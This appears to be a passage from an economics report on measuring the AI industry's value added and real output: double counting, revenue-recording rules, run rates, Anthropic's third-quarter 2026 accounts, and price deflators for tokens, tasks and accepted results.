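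In 1993, China replaced an older net measure in its industrial statistics with value added, which treats depreciation and some services differently. Holz and Lin (2001), in *Pitfalls of China's Industrial Statistics*, found that the older measure averaged about 94 percent of value added between 1952 and 1992, so the choice between the two net measures mattered far less than the choice between net and gross.

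Holz and Lin also show that errors in gross output still matter after a switch to value added. Statisticians calculate value added by subtracting inputs from gross output, so an error in gross output carries over in full to value added. After a 1995 census, the statistics bureau cut its figure for 1994 gross industrial output by about 9 percent but did not make the matching correction to value added. In the AI example, overstating the agent company's $45 of sales by 10 percent raises its estimated value added from $15 to $19.50, an error of 30 percent.

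The Chinese data contain another kind of double count. From 1998, official figures included the state's stake in some mixed-ownership companies under both state-owned industry and another category. AI statistics could easily do the same by including a company that runs a cloud business and develops models in both the "cloud" and "model developer" totals.

### Cells that official tables leave blank

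Nobody can yet fill in the five-firm table for a real economy from official statistics. Published tables are organized by industry and product, and their detail is uneven. Highfill and colleagues note that BEA's tables track three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking separately but have a single category for all engineering services. AI sales likewise sit inside broader categories:

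| Flow in the example | Where official tables put it | Data that could separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser to agent company, $40 | Purchases of software and related services | A survey question on AI spending, or the adviser's invoices |
| Agent company to lab, $30 | Trade between software firms | The lab's billing records, by customer's industry |
| Lab to agent company, $5 | Trade between software firms | The lab's expense records |
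| Lab to cloud firm, $18 | Purchases of computing and data services | Cloud firms' sales of time on AI chips |
| Cloud firm to power company, $3 | Electricity bought for all purposes | Meter readings at data centers |

Official statisticians can put the agent company and the lab in one industry without distorting the result. The firms' $35 of trade then appears as that industry's purchases from itself, and the Leontief method still gives 22 cents of value added per dollar of tax advice. Errors arise when the industry also contains firms that have little to do with AI. Suppose value added is 60 percent of sales for the software industry as a whole. Applying that ratio to the two firms' $75 of sales gives $45, about double the true $22, because they spend a much larger share of their income on inputs than an ordinary software company does.

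Business surveys do not yet supply the missing amounts. Coyle and Poquiz compare two British surveys that found 20 and 19 percent of firms using or testing AI. These surveys measure how many firms use AI, not how much each one buys, so a firm with a single $20 subscription counts the same as one with a $2 million contract. Accounting for firm size can change adoption figures substantially. Brookings cites a US Census Bureau survey in which fewer than 6 percent of firms used AI in 2018, but those firms employed 18 percent of workers.

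Many purchases that include AI also don't list it separately on the invoice. Coyle and Poquiz point to AI features inside products such as Microsoft 365 and Adobe Acrobat. If the adviser's drafting tool came with an office software subscription, even a careful survey respondent might leave it out.

Coyle and Poquiz also argue that an input-output table can record what a firm buys without showing that the firm now works differently. If such tables had existed when steam power arrived, they argue, the tables would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the rise of the factory. The tax adviser's column would likewise show a $40 purchase whether the agent replaced a junior employee or checked that employee's work.

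A national table also cannot trace transactions through foreign suppliers. If the cloud firm is abroad, the table records an $18 import but not what happens next. If the foreign firm then buys $2 of coding help from the agent company, the table shows a $2 export with no link to the import. Coyle and Poquiz therefore call for multiregional tables, which join the input-output tables of many countries. The OECD and the European Union already publish some, but Coyle and Poquiz say these need to be expanded and harmonized to track AI.

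Brookings proposes a separate category for AI services in the industry accounts and, before that, an index of AI use built from providers' records. Providers would convert usage into a common token-based unit and report it by customers' industry and region, without identifying anyone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology could set the counting rules. The data would be timely and add little to the burden on the businesses being measured.

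The index has two weaknesses as a source for an input-output table. First, it counts tokens, and the price per token varies too much for token shares to stand in for spending shares. Providers could fix this by also reporting dollars billed. Second, a provider sees only its direct customers. In the example, the lab would report all of its usage under software, the agent company's industry, and none under tax services. The more businesses buy AI through agent companies and resellers, the more the index would overstate the software industry's use of AI and understate other industries' use. To correct this, agent companies and resellers would also have to report their own sales by industry.

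The most useful single question to add to a business survey would ask firms outside the AI industry how much they paid for AI services. Statisticians could add household, government, foreign and investment purchases of AI to the answers, then subtract what AI companies buy from other industries, to get the AI industry's total value added, just as $40 minus $3 gave $37. They would need data on sales among AI companies, which are harder to observe, only to divide that total among the companies.

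## Estimating value added from AI companies' revenues

Official tables can't yet separate the sales that AI companies make to one another, but analysts can also estimate value added from the companies' published revenues and accounts. Adding up revenues works only if analysts remove sales within the industry, put every company on the same accounting basis and cover the same months. With a company's full accounts, they can calculate its value added directly, but the result depends heavily on whether training counts as investment.

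### What the $72 billion total includes

Bontadini and colleagues divide the AI industry into five layers and estimate the worldwide revenue of each in 2025:

| Layer | What it sells | 2025 revenue | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Chatbots, coding assistants and other finished products | $19 billion | Households, governments and businesses |
| Models | API access to models | $20 billion | Developers and other businesses |
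| Tooling | Software for building and running AI systems | $6.4 billion | Companies that build AI systems |
| Cloud AI | The part of cloud revenue that comes from AI | $27 billion | Mainly model and tooling companies |
| **Software and services** | | **$72 billion** | |
| Chips | AI chips | $180 billion | Cloud companies and large model developers |

They describe the estimates as free of duplication across layers. They count consumer subscriptions only under applications, leave ordinary cloud services out of the cloud figure, and leave chips out of the $72 billion. These choices keep the same sale from appearing in two layers, but they don't subtract what one layer sells to another. The three AI firms in the tax-return example also belong to different layers, so each sale would be counted once, yet their sales total $93 and their value added is only $37.

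Much of the $72 billion is trade within the industry, according to Bontadini and colleagues' description of the buyers. Tooling companies sell only to firms that build AI systems, so customers outside the industry paid at most $66 billion. If the model and cloud companies also sold only to other AI companies, outside customers paid only the $19 billion for applications. The true figure is between the two, because ordinary companies also buy API access to automate their own work.

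Suppose half of the model layer's revenue comes from application companies, and two-thirds of cloud AI revenue comes from AI companies. Trade within the industry is then about $34 billion (10 + 6.4 + 18), and outside customers paid about $38 billion. To estimate value added, the analyst subtracts from the $38 billion what AI companies buy from other industries, such as electricity, and adds the value of the models that labs build for their own use.

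Cloud companies buy chips as investment, so chipmakers' value added belongs in GDP alongside that of the software layers. But an estimate for the United States can't include the whole $180 billion. Carpinelli and colleagues explain that American companies design most AI chips, while mainly Asian companies manufacture them.

Every figure in the table is worldwide, and Bontadini and colleagues assign revenue by who owns the company, not where the work takes place. Dividing $72 billion by US GDP would therefore be wrong even without double counting. Carollo and colleagues make a like-for-like comparison and find that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's gross output.

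The table is also already out of date. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the company-research firm Sacra, Anthropic's usage-based sales were $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the whole model layer earned in 2025.

One kind of double counting may remain even under Bontadini and colleagues' rules. They give Amazon's Bedrock, through which companies can buy Anthropic's Claude models, as an example of a cloud seller, and Anthropic's API as an example of a model seller. A single payment for Claude through Bedrock can therefore add to both layers, and how much it adds depends on how each company records the sale.

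### Gross and net recording

When a customer buys a model through a cloud platform, the lab and the cloud company split the payment. Accountants determine which of them is the principal, the company that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service. The principal records the full price as revenue and the other company's share as an expense, which is called gross recording. The other company, the agent, records only its own share as revenue, which is called net recording.

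Anthropic regards itself as the principal, so when a customer pays $100 for its models through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, found the same treatment in the company's public filing for its stock market listing. OpenAI records only its share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different accounting conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

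Suppose the cloud company keeps $20 of a $100 sale:

| | Lab's revenue | Cloud company's revenue | Sum | Lab's share | Cloud company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab is the principal | $100 | $20 | $120 | $80 | $20 |
| Cloud company is the principal | $80 | $100 | $180 | $80 | $20 |

The last two columns give each company's value added before subtracting its other inputs, and they don't depend on the recording method. Net recording lowers the lab's reported revenue but can raise the industry's summed revenue, because the cloud company then records the full price.

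An analyst therefore needs to know whether a lab reports gross or net revenue before subtracting the cloud company's share. The two companies' combined value added is the $100 that the customer paid. If the lab reports gross revenue and the analyst forgets to subtract the share, the total comes to $120. If the lab reports net revenue and the analyst subtracts the share again, it comes to $80.

The difference in method explains only part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. In September 2026, Axios compared annualized revenue of more than $65 billion at Anthropic with more than $40 billion at OpenAI. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances said that net recording would lower its figure by 6 to 10 percent, which would reduce the gap from about $25 billion to between $19 billion and $21 billion. The 6 to 10 percent estimate comes from one unnamed source, and the percentage will change as the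 share of sales through cloud platforms changes.

### Run-rate revenue

The $65 billion and $40 billion are run rates, which are recent sales scaled up to a full year. Reuters Breakingviews, citing a person familiar with the matter, described Anthropic's formula (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue.

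The formula exaggerates short bursts of use, which are common with agents. If a customer spends $10 million on a large software migration in 28 days and then stops, Anthropic's revenue rises by $10 million but its run rate rises by $130 million. The run rate falls again a month later, when that spending leaves the 28-day window.

A growing company's year-end run rate overstates its revenue for that year. According to Sacra, Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, but the company recognized $4.6 billion in revenue (recorded as earned) over the year. A 2025 industry total built from year-end run rates would have counted Anthropic's sales at about twice their actual amount.

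Anthropic's "annual" revenue in autumn 2026 could be given as about $35 billion (the 12 months to September), $68 billion (third-quarter revenue multiplied by four) or $80 billion (Sacra's estimate of the run rate at the end of October). Value added is measured over a particular period, so an estimate of it has to start from the revenue recognized in the same months as the GDP figure.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

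Some cloud companies own part of the labs that rent their computers. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, according to an April company filing described in Fortune (2026). Amazon then invested another $5 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years.

Google is also both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In its amended filing, the *S-1/A-1*, the company describes the holders of its separate class of non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners."

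Buying shares isn't production, so the investment itself adds nothing to GDP. The lab's spending of the money does raise the cloud company's sales, and the effect on GDP then depends on what the lab does with the computing. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and the lab spends all of it on the cloud company's computers. The table ignores staff and the cloud company's own inputs:

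| Use of the computing | Cloud company's sales | Cloud company's value added | Lab's value added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers who pay $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion |
| Serving customers who pay $4 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | −$6 billion | $4 billion |
| Training a model the lab will use for years | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion |

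The cloud company reports the same sales in every row. If the lab sells its service below cost, its negative value added cancels part of the cloud company's, so total value added equals what customers paid. An analyst who looks only at the cloud company's accounts would miss the $6 billion.

Training is an exception because a model with no buyer enters GDP at its cost. Supplier-financed training therefore raises measured GDP, by $10 billion here, even if the model later proves to be worth little. The increase comes from the training and would be the same if a bank had lent the lab the money.

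A common worry is that suppliers who invest in AI companies are in effect paying themselves, and that AI sales would collapse without their money. Amazon's $25 billion of new investment in Anthropic, if all of it arrives, would cover at most a quarter of the $100 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. Its customers were therefore covering its computing bills, although bills it has not yet paid and staff pay in shares can raise that figure.

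Purchase commitments can also mislead, because they count as inputs or investment only when the supplier delivers. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026.

Changes in the value of these stakes also stay out of value added, although they can dominate a company's reported profit. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. Cape Fear Advisors explains in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic records a charge matching the investor's gain. Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 included $21.9 billion of such charges, on convertible notes and other financing. An analyst should therefore start from the operating result, which excludes these items.

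### From a lab's accounts to value added

Suppose a lab has revenue of 100. It spends 40 on computing to serve customers, 45 on computing for training, 15 on research staff, 20 on other staff, and 10 on other purchases. Its costs come to 130, so it loses 30.

If training counts as investment, the lab's output includes the model it built, valued at its cost of 60 (45 + 15). The right-hand column shows what happens if statisticians treat training as a running cost instead:

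| | Training as investment | Training as running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to customers | 100 | 100 |
| Model built for own use | 60 | 0 |
| **Output** | **160** | **100** |
| Computing to serve customers | 40 | 40 |
| Computing for training | 45 | 45 |
| Other purchases | 10 | 10 |
| **Inputs** | **95** | **95** |
| **Value added** | **65** | **5** |
| of which pay | 35 | 35 |
| of which operating surplus | 30 | −30 |

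Inputs are the same in both columns because the lab buys training computing from a cloud company either way. Only output differs, by 60, the cost of the model. The bottom two rows can be used to check this from the income side. Pay is 35, and counting the model as output turns the lab's loss of 30 into a surplus of 30.

Staff pay is part of value added, so a company can lose money and still add value. An analyst who subtracts staff pay along with computing costs will get the lab's operating surplus instead of its value added. An analyst can also easily add the cost of training computing to output but forget the research staff's pay, which gives 50 instead of 65.

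Depreciation also has to be added back if the lab owns equipment. If 25 of the 40 it spends on serving customers were depreciation on its own servers, its inputs would be 70 instead of 95. Gross value added would then be 90 if training counts as investment and 30 if it doesn't.

A sensible way to estimate value added is to start with operating profit or loss, add all pay and depreciation, and then add the cost of models the lab built for its own use. This is usually easier than listing every purchase because it needs only four figures, though companies' published accounts often don't show all of them.

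### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's filing is the best available test of the method. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up 47 percent from the second quarter. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, so the company had an operating loss of $567 million. Sacra gives the filing's figure for computing and infrastructure, and the rest follows by subtraction:

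| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | Output |
| Computing and infrastructure | $9.86 billion | Input, except depreciation on Anthropic's own equipment |
| Matching employees' donations | $2.0 billion | Not an input |
| All other operating expenses | $5.7 billion | Pay is value added; purchases are inputs |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | |

The national accounts would not count Anthropic's donation charge as an input, because it is a gift or a form of pay. They would not count stock-based pay as an input either. Nolan reports that without these two items Anthropic had an operating profit equal to 15 percent of revenue, or about $2.5 billion.

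The $2.5 billion is therefore a minimum for Anthropic's value added before any model counts as investment. It would equal value added only if Anthropic paid its staff entirely in shares and owned no equipment. A rough maximum treats all other expenses as pay, except the cloud platforms' share of sales. If that share is 6 percent of revenue, the low end of the range Axios reported, the maximum is $16.96 billion − $9.86 billion − $1.0 billion, or about $6.1 billion. Any depreciation included in the computing line would raise both figures.

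Counting training as investment changes the result more than anything else. If half of the computing went to research, as Korinek and McKelvey assume for the industry, value added would rise by $4.9 billion, to between $7.5 billion and $11 billion. Including research staff's pay would raise the maximum further, and excluding models that Anthropic withdraws within a year would lower both figures. Each 10 percentage points of computing attributed to training instead of serving customers adds about $1 billion.

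Value added probably grew more slowly than revenue in the third quarter if training is not counted as investment. Sacra reports that revenue was 2.08 times computing and infrastructure expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. This expense therefore rose about 78 percent, while revenue minus this expense rose only about 18 percent, from $6.0 billion to $7.1 billion. If most of the extra computing went to training, value added could have grown much faster than 18 percent when training is counted as investment.

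About half of the computing expense, $5.0 billion, was for short-term contracts. Rijo reports that these cost significantly more than multi-year ones. If the same computing had cost $3 billion under a long-term contract, Anthropic's value added would have been $2 billion higher and its suppliers' $2 billion lower. Anthropic expects its own dedicated infrastructure to replace short-term computing over time. That should raise its value added, because it will rent less computing and pay less for it.

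An analyst would need several more figures to replace these ranges with an estimate:

- **Computing for customers and for training.** The computing line combines them, so it gives neither a gross margin nor the cost of new models.
- **Cash pay, with research staff separate.** The total is value added, and the research part also belongs in the cost of new models.
- **Depreciation.** Without it, the analyst can't tell how much of the computing line Anthropic bought from other companies.
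- **The cloud platforms' share of sales.** The 6 to 10 percent range comes from a press report about annualized revenue.
- **The location of the work.** Production abroad doesn't belong in US GDP.

Adding Anthropic's revenue to an industry total also requires knowing who its customers are. Its five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of its revenue, or $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. If some of them sell AI applications, adding their revenue to Anthropic's would count their payments to Anthropic twice. Anthropic's value added does not depend on who its customers are.

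The method works for a company that does little besides AI. Google and Meta run some of the largest labs but, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out, don't disclose the revenues and profits of their AI research units. The big cloud companies don't formally separate AI from their other cloud business either. An analyst calculating value added for the whole industry would therefore have to estimate output as well as inputs for several of its largest companies.

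## Adjusting for falling prices and better models

Spending on AI can grow because buyers get more of it or because they pay more for the same thing. To separate the two, statisticians divide the change in spending by the change in a price index, called a deflator, to get the change in real output. If spending doubles while the price halves, buyers receive four times as much.

Deciding what counts as "the same thing" is difficult with AI because the models on sale change every few months. Depending on the price measure, one year's growth in American spending implies anything from a 2.6-fold to an 85-fold rise in output.

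### Why the price of a token is a poor deflator

Deflating spending by the average price per token gives a token count, which includes all the re-reading that agent pipelines add. If the price per token falls 40 percent while an agent's tokens per job triple, the price of a finished job rises 80 percent (0.6 × 3 = 1.8), but the job is counted as three times as much output.

The median prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 between late 2023 and late 2025, and replies tripled in length, according to OpenRouter data quoted in *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing. Some of this growth reflects a change in the mix of jobs, since programming rose from 11 percent of the tokens to more than half.

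The amount of text in a token can also change. Rob May's newsletter *Tokenminning* cites a software vendor's finding that Anthropic's newest models split the same code into about 30 percent more tokens than their predecessors, at the same list price. If that is right, customers pay about 30 percent more to process the same file, but an index of list prices per token shows no change.

Better models cause the opposite error. A new model may cost as much per token as the old one but finish jobs the old one failed. Official price indexes are often matched-model indexes, which follow the same product from month to month and so miss improvements that arrive as new products. Zhu (2026) used this method in *The Price of Intelligence* and found that list prices for text and code models fell only 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu also notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics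 prices software this way in its consumer price index.

### The cheapest model at each level of ability

Korinek and McKelvey track the price of a fixed level of ability. They start with weekly records of the lowest input price in each performance tier of models on OpenRouter. For each pair of consecutive months, they calculate the price change with Fisher's formula, which averages two results, one weighted by the earlier month's purchases and the other by the later month's. They then multiply the monthly changes together.

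Suppose the cheapest model in a basic tier drops from $0.20 to $0.16 per million tokens, the cheapest in an advanced tier drops from $2.00 to $1.50, and buyers spend equally on both. The index falls about 22.5 percent. If a new top tier opens that month at $10, it enters the index only in the following month's comparison, so its arrival doesn't count as a price rise.

In the real series, the price of a token at constant ability fell about 97 percent a year, or roughly a quarter every month, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens after a year. But models' answers to benchmark questions also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the dollar bought only about 16 times as many answers (35 ÷ 2.2). The price of an answer therefore fell 94 percent. Korinek and McKelvey point out that quality-adjusted price falls of 20 to 30 percent a year count as outliers even in fast-moving fields such as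 semiconductors.

The allowance for longer answers is based on benchmark questions, but agents' token use per job could easily grow faster. If token use per job grew tenfold in a year, the price of a job would fall 71 percent instead of 94 percent, and the estimate of real growth would shrink by more than three-quarters.

### Launch prices divided by a capability score

Bontadini and colleagues collected 21 releases of leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI between March 2023 and March 2026, and averaged each model's input and output list prices at launch. The average for GPT-4, the starting point, was $45 per million tokens. They then divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

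A trend line through the results gives the annual change. The 13 mainstream releases count fully, and six that launched at premium prices count for a quarter each. Bontadini and colleagues left out two others: a specialist version of GPT-5.2 at $94.50, and DeepSeek's R1 at $1.37, which they treat as a one-time competitive shock. The remaining 19 releases give these trends:

| Index | Annual change | 95 percent interval |
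|---|---|---|
| Launch price per token | −24.5% | −46% to +6% |
| Launch price divided by capability score | −38.5% | −56% to −14% |

The margins of error are wide enough that the raw token price may not have fallen at all. The adjusted figure also doesn't follow from the method as described. Bontadini and colleagues put the capability score at about 130 in June 2024, growing 8 points a year before that spring and 15 points a year after it. At those rates, the score would have risen from about 119 to about 156 over the three years. Dividing by it turns the March 2026 price of $21 into about $16 at GPT-4's level of ability, but they report about $8. The same arithmetic implies a fall of about 31 percent a year, compared with the paper's 38.5 percent. *Our AI work* (Haskel, 2026), a co-author's summary, gives 30 percent. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its figure may change.

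A deeper problem with dividing by the score is that it has no natural zero. If its designers had added 100 points to every model's score, the gain from 119 to 156 would be a gain from 219 to 256, or 17 percent instead of 31. The price index would then fall more slowly, although the models were the same. Revisions to the score can also move the index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for the score, introduced in November 2026.

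Zhu avoids the zero problem with a hedonic index. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) explains that this method treats a product, such as a computer or a car, as a set of characteristics and compares prices with those characteristics held constant. The only characteristic Zhu uses is a capability score estimated from 4,605 benchmark results. A regression on list prices estimates how much more buyers pay for a more capable model and how prices change each month at constant capability. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every score would not change the index.

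The calculation is easiest to follow in logarithms, where percentage changes can be added. The average log list price rose by 0.07 a year, while model improvements were worth 0.58 a year at the prices buyers faced. The quality-adjusted log price therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year, a fall of about 40 percent (interval 10 to 59 percent) that came entirely from better models.

### One spending figure, eight growth rates

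Other researchers measure the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score with the cheapest model that can do so. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that this cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the decline at 13-fold a year.

The table applies each measure to the 142 percent growth in US spending on AI computing that Korinek and McKelvey estimate for 2025. The studies cover different months, so the eight results show how much the choice of deflator matters but are not estimates for the same year.

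| Price measure | Annual change in price | Real output, as a multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Same models followed over time (Zhu) | −7% | 2.6 |
| Launch price per token (Bontadini and colleagues) | −24.5% | 3.2 |
| Launch price divided by capability score (Bontadini and colleagues) | −38.5% | 3.9 |
| Hedonic index (Zhu) | −40% | 4.0 |
| Cost of a fixed benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | −80% to −90% | 12 to 24 |
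| Cost of a fixed level of performance (Epoch AI) | −92% | 31 |
| Cheapest model per tier, allowing for longer answers (Korinek and McKelvey) | −94% | 39 |
| Cheapest model per tier, per token (Korinek and McKelvey) | −97% | 85 |

Spending rose to 2.42 times its earlier level. Dividing that by 0.615, to account for a 38.5 percent fall in price, gives 3.9. Multiplying 2.42 by 16 instead gives 38.7, or growth of more than 3,700 percent.

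Korinek and McKelvey apply the 39-fold figure only to the half of computing that serves customers. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year, which gives nearly 9-fold growth. Their headline figure is the simple average of the two, growth of 2,271 percent, or about 24-fold. Fisher's formula would give less, about 19-fold, because it also counts the later year's prices, when answers are very cheap.

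Their "AI GDP" measure grows even faster. *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a review of their paper, argues that such growth rates describe productive capacity and should not be read as growth in ordinary GDP or welfare.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The two main indexes price different units. Korinek and McKelvey allow for longer answers, while Bontadini and colleagues price a token. Per token, their estimates of real growth are 85-fold and 3.9-fold, respectively. If answers from frontier models also became 2.2 times as long each year, the price of an answer in the second index would rise 35 percent (0.615 × 2.2 = 1.35) and real output would grow only 1.8-fold. Putting both indexes on the same basis therefore widens the gap.

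Much of the remaining difference between the indexes comes from which models each one follows. An index of the cheapest model in each tier fits buyers who switch whenever a cheaper equivalent appears. But many buyers move to the newest model, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. In a June note that Fortune (2026) describes, Citadel Securities saw the market dividing between frontier AI for a few tech-heavy firms and "everyday" AI for everyone else. A single deflator would measure price changes poorly for both groups.

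Choosing the cheapest models can't explain everything, though. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among fairly capable models, and it fell between 37 and 57 percent a year depending on the threshold, far less than 97 percent. The rate of decline also depends on the period. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall at all from January to July 2026. Using the earlier rates for a 2026 estimate would probably overstate real growth.

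The fixed-score studies vary for similar reasons. An earlier Epoch AI study estimated price declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to a later starting date and partly to counting the extra tokens that newer models use. When they included models that a cheaper and better model had already overtaken, prices fell almost half as fast.

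All of these indexes use list prices, so they miss discounts. Ramp's effective price includes discounts, and it fell over roughly the months when Zhu's index was flat. But it doesn't hold quality constant.

Korinek and McKelvey also combine spending on computing with prices for finished AI services, which works only if AI companies' profit margins stay constant. If competition cuts margins and service prices drop 20 percent while spending on chips stays the same, the calculation shows 25 percent more output (1 ÷ 0.8). They consider constant margins consistent with the limited evidence.

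Benchmarks are a weakness of every quality adjustment here, because models may have seen the questions in training. Zhu linked older and newer models through ten benchmarks and found warning signs of this in six. Removing those six cut the estimated annual price fall from 40 to 29 percent, with an interval that includes zero. The ranking of models barely changed, but a price index depends on the size of the quality gaps between them.

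Zhu's 40 percent price decline is the best current choice for converting customer spending into real output, with the 29 to 59 percent range from the alternative methods alongside it. Zhu's estimate covers far more models than the 19-release index and doesn't assume that everyone buys the cheapest model. With price declines in that range, spending growth of 142 percent means real output rose to between 3.4 and 5.9 times its earlier level. The 39-fold figure is better suited to measuring how much more AI of a given ability the same money could buy.

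### A price index for coding work

Pricing what models produce is an alternative to scoring them. Bigspin AI's *The Decline of Token-Level Purchasing Power* (2026) does this for one model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using 5,851 coding sessions between February 5 and April 15, 2026. The sessions come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of developers' exchanges with coding agents on their own projects.

The index works like a consumer price index with a basket of five engineering products. These include code and documentation, files changed, pull requests (proposed changes to a project), and knowledge that the agent saves for later, such as a planning document. The price of each product is the number of output tokens used in a period divided by the number of units produced. Bigspin AI held the dollar price of a token constant, so the index reflects only changes in tokens per product.

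By mid-April a token produced about 23 percent of what it had in early February, so the products took more than four times as many tokens to make. The number of tokens needed rose for all five. Bigspin AI made a small correction for quality because 95 percent of committed lines still existed four days later, up from about 90 percent.

A shift in what people asked the agent to do could explain much of this rise. If the share of output tokens used to write code fell from 60 percent in February to 20 percent in April, the index would triple even if each line took the same number of tokens to write. Bigspin AI strongly suspects a shift from writing code toward thinking and explaining. In most *SWE-chat* sessions the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it, so even a modest shift in the mix of sessions can change the index substantially.

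The index also excludes input tokens, which account for most of an agent's cost. It covers only ten weeks of one model's use, and its periods were chosen around events that Anthropic described in an April review of service problems. These limits make it unsuitable for deflating the industry's sales. But it does show that tokens per unit of work can change several-fold within weeks at the same list price, which none of the indexes in the earlier table would capture.

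### Pricing by token, by task and by accepted result

A hypothetical company uses an agent to answer customers' complaints. In the second year, the price of tokens halves, the agent uses three times as many tokens per attempt, and customers accept 90 percent of its solutions, up from 50 percent. The company's spending rises 142 percent.

| Unit | Price, year 1 | Price, year 2 | Change in price | Real output, as a multiple of year 1 |
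|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million tokens | $2.00 | $1.00 | −50% | 4.8 |
| Attempted task | $1.00 | $1.50 | +50% | 1.6 |
| Accepted result | $2.00 | $1.67 | −17% | 2.9 |

The number of complaints resolved grew 2.9-fold. Deflating by the token price overstates this growth because it counts longer processing as output, while deflating by the price per attempt understates it because it leaves out the higher success rate.

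The token works as a unit when the amount of text per job and the model's ability stay about the same, as when a program sorts emails with a fixed prompt and returns one label for each. For agents, it works only over short periods with the same model and software.

Measuring the cost of a fixed set of tasks captures changes in token use, which can affect cost more than differences in list price do. The investor Tunguz relays company figures showing that Claude Opus 4.5 cost 67 percent more per token than Sonnet but used 76 percent fewer tokens to reach the same outcome, so a task that cost $1 with Sonnet cost $0.40 with Opus. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.8, among the most expensive models per token, completes a typical business task to a set standard for about $2.56, and calls it the best model for the money.

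Comparisons like these also need to hold the result constant. Tunguz reports that running one set of benchmarks cost $3,357 on GPT-5.5 and $4,685 on Opus 4.8, which scored within a point of each other. Because the scores were nearly equal, the 40 percent gap is a real difference in price. If one model had scored much higher, part of the gap would have reflected better work.

A per-task deflator also requires someone to rerun the same tasks regularly and record how many tokens they use. Zhu had token counts from only one point in time, summer 2026, and applied them to earlier months. Some of the resulting indexes showed a rise in the price per task and others a fall, and every uncertainty interval included zero change.

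The **accepted result** is the best unit for agents whose work has a clear test, such as a resolved complaint or a repair that passes its tests. Cost per accepted result includes the cost of failed runs, and the number of calls the pipeline made doesn't affect the count of results. Some sellers already bill in a similar way. According to Bontadini and colleagues, Salesforce charges a fixed rate for each conversation its Agentforce product completes, though a completed conversation may still leave the customer's problem unsolved. Bontadini and colleagues propose adjusting such prices for the share of real tasks an agent can finish without human help.

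An average price per result is reliable only if the results stay comparable. Suppose easy complaints cost $1 each to resolve and hard ones $5. If hard complaints rise from 20 to 50 percent of the total, the average goes from $1.80 to $3.00, although neither price has changed. The analyst should track the two groups separately and combine their price changes with fixed weights. The buyer's standard for accepting work also has to stay constant. Open-ended research or design may have no stable standard, in which case a fixed set of tasks graded by experts is the better option.

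### What the deflator changes in GDP

A faster-falling AI deflator raises real GDP directly when households or foreign customers buy the AI, or when it becomes part of an investment. When a business uses the AI as an input, a faster-falling deflator mainly shifts real value added from the buyer's industry to the AI industry.

The tax adviser from the earlier example sells $100 of tax returns and buys $40 of agent software in both years. The number, price and quality of the returns don't change. Statisticians often calculate real value added by deflating output and inputs separately and then subtracting inputs from output, a method called double deflation. In the first year the adviser's value added is $60.

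| Annual fall in AI prices | Software at last year's prices | Adviser's real value added | AI suppliers' real value added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| 38.5% | $65 | $35 | $65 | $100 |
| 94% | $640 | −$540 | $640 | $100 |

The total stays at $100 because it depends on the price of tax returns. (The AI suppliers' figures leave out what they buy from other industries.) But in the last row, the adviser's contribution is negative, because the deflator counts the software in each return as 16 times as much input as the year before, while the return hasn't changed. A negative figure suggests that the quality adjustment counts capability the buyer isn't using.

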